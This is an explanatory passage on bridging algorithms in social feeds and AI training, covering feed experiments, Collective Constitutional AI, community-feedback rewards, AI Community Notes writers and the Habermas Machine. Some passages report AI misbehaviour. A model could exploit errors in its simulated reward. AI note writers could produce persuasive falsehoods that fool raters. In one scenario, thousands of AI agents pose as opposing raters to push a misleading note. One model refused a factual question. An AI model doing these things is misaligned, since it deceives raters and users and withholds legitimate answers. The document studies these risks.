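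In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feed rankings without needing a platform's co-operation. They recruited 9,386 people to install a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They kept the normal ranking for a control group of 2,729 and randomly assigned the others to one of five alternatives. The table gives each alternative's effect, in standard deviations (SD), on affective polarisation (the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other).

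| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
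| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Stray and colleagues pooled the five groups, as they had planned in advance, and found a reduction of 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. It shrank partly because people cooled towards their own side. General trust in others rose slightly, but empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not measurably change.

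The pooled result supports bridging-based ranking less than it first appears to. The effect of Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to Ovadya's definition, was not significant. Diverse Approval also used a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would like, whereas Polis and Community Notes use people's actual approval. Uprank Bridging judged a post's tone without considering who approved of it. The rankers with significant effects also demoted hostile posts or simply added news. Still, all five estimates were in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart, so it does not show that Diverse Approval failed.

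Ovadya had suggested that bridging might reduce engagement with a platform at first and increase it later. In the pooled results, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

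In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it expects larger effects if a platform adopts these algorithms. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to post differently. Ovadya's central argument is that ranking can change those incentives, which an experiment that alters feeds for a few thousand scattered readers cannot test.

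Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. The project should show whether people want such feeds. But it leaves the choice to each user, and Ovadya's objection to middleware was that people who prefer divisive feeds would keep rewarding divisive posts.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes another experiment on Bluesky, in which 2,000 American partisans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks in 2024. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological for comparison, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. Because the third feed weights posts by who wrote them, it is related to bridging but does not test it directly.

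### Prosocial media and X's pilot label

The economist Glen Weyl, Thorburn, Tang and others have proposed a more ambitious redesign called "prosocial media". Each post would carry labels showing which communities it brings together and which communities' range of views it represents fairly. People and communities could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, so the platform would depend less on advertising.

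X is testing a much simpler label. At TED, Coleman and colleagues showed a pilot that labels some posts "liked by people from different perspectives". Their example was a post about the airline Delta refusing to let members of Congress skip the airport security queue. X does not move these posts up the feed for now. Coleman hopes that people will find the label interesting and start writing posts that earn it, but he gave no results. The Delta post is closer to uncontroversial content than to a dispute between left and right, although Coleman said that the pilot also finds agreement on immigration, taxes and international conflicts.

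### Whether bridging suppresses useful conflict

In February 2022 Austin Clyde responded in Tech Policy Press to an earlier version of Ovadya's proposal. Clyde argued that algorithms designed to reduce polarisation could hurt democracy, because conflict may be part of how a democracy decides what to do. A movement for an unpopular cause rarely has support on both sides when it starts, and a feed that rewards such support would make the movement harder to find.

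Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism. He wants research into how to tell constructive from destructive conflict, and citizens' assemblies to set the goals. He also points out that no ranking is neutral. A chronological feed favours people with time to post, and an engagement-based one favours people good at provoking others, so activists already depend on someone's choice of algorithm.

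That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present system is neutral, but it does not show that bridging would treat unpopular causes better. The assemblies are also still mostly a proposal. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a panel of academics judged the entries and the researchers chose the final five rankers.

The danger also depends on what a platform ranks. When a contested note fails, the post stays in place and people can keep arguing about it, whereas a bridging feed would push down the contested post itself. Diverse Approval kept politics in the feed by replacing political posts only with other political posts, but posts for a cause that one party rejects would still be replaced by posts for a cause that both parties like.

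## Bridging in the training of AI models, 2022 to 2026

Like social media feeds, chatbots learn from what people approve of. Developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer raters will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

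The usual reward model gives each answer a single score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, if 80 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Training pushes the chatbot towards A by the same amount whether the 20 dissenters have nothing in common or all belong to one religious minority. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that this amplifies majority views and makes answers less varied. The raters may also be a poor sample of the public, so the view most of them hold may not be the public's majority view.

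A bridging reward would be high only when raters who usually disagree with each other all approve. Researchers have explored this idea starting from Polis and from Community Notes.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces some human ratings with a written list of principles. A model judges pairs of answers against principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices guide the training. Anthropic had written the original list itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, to get a list from the public.

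In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

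Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers worked down the ranking until they also had 95, which set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

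The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. With two groups, the product can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees. If both groups agree at the same rate, that rate must be about 85%. Still, few statements divided people (the median score was 0.70), so an ordinary vote count might have picked much the same principles as the bridging formula.

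Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, whereas the standard model refused to answer.

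The experiment shows that a sample of the public can produce a usable constitution. It provides less evidence about bridging, because the researchers did not train a third model on principles chosen by majority vote. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. The votes also did not establish what the model should do when two principles conflict.

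### A general case for public deliberation

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that governments, companies and powerful AI systems should act on the "will of humanity", and that tools such as Polis and Remesh should help to find out what that is. Ovadya is a co-author. Megill, Huang and Michiel Bakker, a researcher who later worked on several of the systems described below, took part in the discussions behind the paper.

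The proposal imagines a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about what people want. Participants fill in part of it, and a model estimates the rest. When an AI system considers an action, a language model predicts the consequences and rates how well they fit each statement, from −1 to 1. One way to score the action is then:

score = sum over all statements of (public support × fit with the predicted consequences)

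"Public support" is difficult to define because it has to combine everyone's answers into one number. If 80 people fully support a statement (+1) and 20 fully reject it (−1), the average is 0.6. A bridging rule that used the average of the less favourable group would give −1. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on which rule is right, so their argument supports public input to AI but doesn't settle whether a bridging rule should be used to combine that input.

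Konya, Ovadya and others continued this work in *Chain of Alignment* (2024), where they sought to combine public will with expert knowledge when aligning language models. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Konya, Thorburn, Bakker and colleagues used collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

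### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

The proposal from Community Notes, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), puts bridging into the reward itself. Li, De and colleagues, including Coleman and Baxter, describe it in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025).

AI models and people write notes for a single pool. Human contributors rate them, and the usual algorithm decides which ones to show. A reward model learns from these ratings to predict how various types of user would rate a new note. From the predicted ratings, the system estimates the note's intercept (helpfulness across viewpoints). This estimate is the reward, and training adjusts the AI writer to produce notes that score higher.

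The table applies the simplified Birdwatch formula to two drafts, assuming the reward model simulates 80 raters on one side and 20 on the other.

| Draft | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.16 |

Training for overall approval would favour A, and RLCF would favour B. Li and colleagues set out RLCF as a research agenda and did not train a model. At TED in 2026, Baxter also described what RLCF "would look like".

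*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" in a different sense, for training a model to propose research ideas that are likely to earn citations. The reward doesn't depend on whether the people citing a paper usually disagree with each other, so the method is not bridging.

### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. People still do all the rating. An AI writer's daily quota rises with its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that reach helpful status minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

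Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the number of notes shown each day, including those written by people, rose 86% in just over a year. Their program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of all ratings. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that received a helpful one.

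One of the Community Writer's two models, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. This is close to RLCF, but the description would also fit training on plain approval, without separate predictions for people who disagree. The evaluation compares the whole program with other writers, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

Bridging plays a clearer part in the program's filters. Another customised model predicts whether each draft would reach helpful status and rejects drafts that probably would not. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the program drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. It can also delete a note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. These filters save raters' time, but people then judge only the notes that the software predicts they will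 find helpful.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a test from outside X, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13% reached helpful status, against 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

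They conclude that people across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Their main statistical model implies that raters far to the right preferred the human notes. The AI writer used prompts, web searches and filters and was not trained on ratings, so its results are a baseline that RLCF would need to improve on.

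### Notes co-written by people and AI

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok then selects which suggestions to use in a new version. At TED, Coleman said that the suggestions could also be used to train the model to research better and write more neutrally.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined every such note up to early May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged a claim were linked to larger gains, and those from people with strongly partisan rating histories to smaller ones.

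Even so, only 1.8% of the co-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. One likely reason is that co-written notes had fewer raters, with a median of five across all versions of a note, versus 23 for human notes. They may also have dealt with harder posts, since 76.5% of those posts had no other proposed note. About one suggestion in 20 objected to using AI at all.

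### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind had already built a system that predicts what people on different sides will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups, usually of five, who discuss questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

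Each participant writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces a revised set for another vote.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. Groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement after using the machine, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not move.

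The election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that counts everyone equally. If three out of five people rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last. When no statement has a majority of first places, the method can favour a compromise. It does not count as bridging, however, because it never requires approval from both sides.

People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticism stage, this rose to 0.36 in the final statements, so minorities had more than a proportional say. Participants' own views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

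DeepMind could have used a rule closer to bridging. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, Bakker and colleagues tested several ways to combine preferences in a 2022 predecessor. One counted only the preference of the most dissatisfied participant. This method protects minorities without identifying groups, but it lets one person veto a statement, and people can gain influence by exaggerating their dislike.

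### Agreement, accuracy and blandness

Rewarding a model for agreement does not necessarily reward it for accuracy. Baxter counts on opponents' scrutiny to keep notes accurate, and Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But those notes were written before X admitted AI writers, and approval may be a less reliable sign of accuracy once a model learns to maximise approval. Li and colleagues warn that AI writers could become very good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong, with enough apparent evidence to fool careful raters. They suggest giving raters AI assistants, including a pair that argue for and against a note.

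RLCF adds another possible source of error because its reward comes from simulated raters, and a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that reward models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or whose views are rare in the training data. Community Notes has a good safeguard because real people rate every note before it appears. An ordinary chatbot trained with RLCF would lack this safeguard, since it answers immediately and without a panel of raters.

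Li and colleagues also expect a simple version of RLCF to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They propose rewarding notes that take a new approach, as well as those with high predicted scores. The evidence from Collective Constitutional AI is mixed. The public model more often answered contentious questions that had a factual answer, but it also more often declined to give political opinions. Its answers were slightly further than the standard model's from those of every American political group. People may have wanted a chatbot that declines to take sides, but this would be a poor result for a system meant to help them reach a decision.

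### Fake raters

Because bridging gives so much weight to agreement between opponents, an attacker can gain a lot by faking that agreement. Konya and colleagues warned in 2023 that groups of people or bots could collude to distort a deliberation. At TED, Tang described a more specific scenario to Baxter, in which one person runs 5,000 AI agents, some behaving like left-wing users and others like right-wing users. The agents rate notes normally for a long time, then all approve the same misleading note during an election.

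Baxter replied partly by citing X's checks for near-identical histories and its comparisons with random samples of raters. X also requires a phone number from a trusted carrier and gives less weight to raters with poor reputations. If a bad note still appears, the attention it attracts brings in more raters, who can vote it down.

These measures make an attack harder, but the agents in Tang's scenario would get around some of them. Their varied histories would keep them from looking like copies of one person, and months of sensible ratings would earn them good reputations. The random sample is probably the best defence, as long as fake accounts are a small share of the people X samples from. Baxter gave no test results for such an attack and accepted that incorrect notes sometimes appear. Training would also make the damage harder to undo, because a model that had learned from fake ratings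 would keep what it learned until someone retrained it, whereas raters can remove a false note within hours.

### Keeping disagreement instead

Halpern and colleagues propose a different remedy for RLHF. They train several reward models, each representing a consistent point of view, and weight them to reproduce the division among raters. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, reward models with 80% of the total weight should score A higher, and the rest should score B higher. They call this pairwise calibration. They then use each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot.

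They prove that fairly few reward models are enough to make the average error small, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general. Leaving out extreme reward models reduces accuracy only slightly. In their experiments, the sets they trained matched the division among raters better than the best possible single reward model.

The pluralistic approach doesn't require information about who gave which rating, whereas bridging requires data on who usually disagrees. This makes the pluralistic approach easier to use with existing data, and it avoids dividing people into fixed camps. But it treats a principled minority the same as a scattering of careless raters if the percentages match.

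A developer with several chatbots must still decide which one answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users a range of answers, letting them choose a version, picking one at random according to the weights, or merging the answers into one. Letting users choose invites an objection like Ovadya's to middleware, since many may prefer a chatbot that flatters their side. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of versions small partly to limit echo chambers. Showing a range of answers suits questions about values better than questions of fact, such as whether the moon landing happened. Merging the answers, or writing a single note for everyone, requires a rule for combining views, so the developer must again choose between majority approval and bridging.
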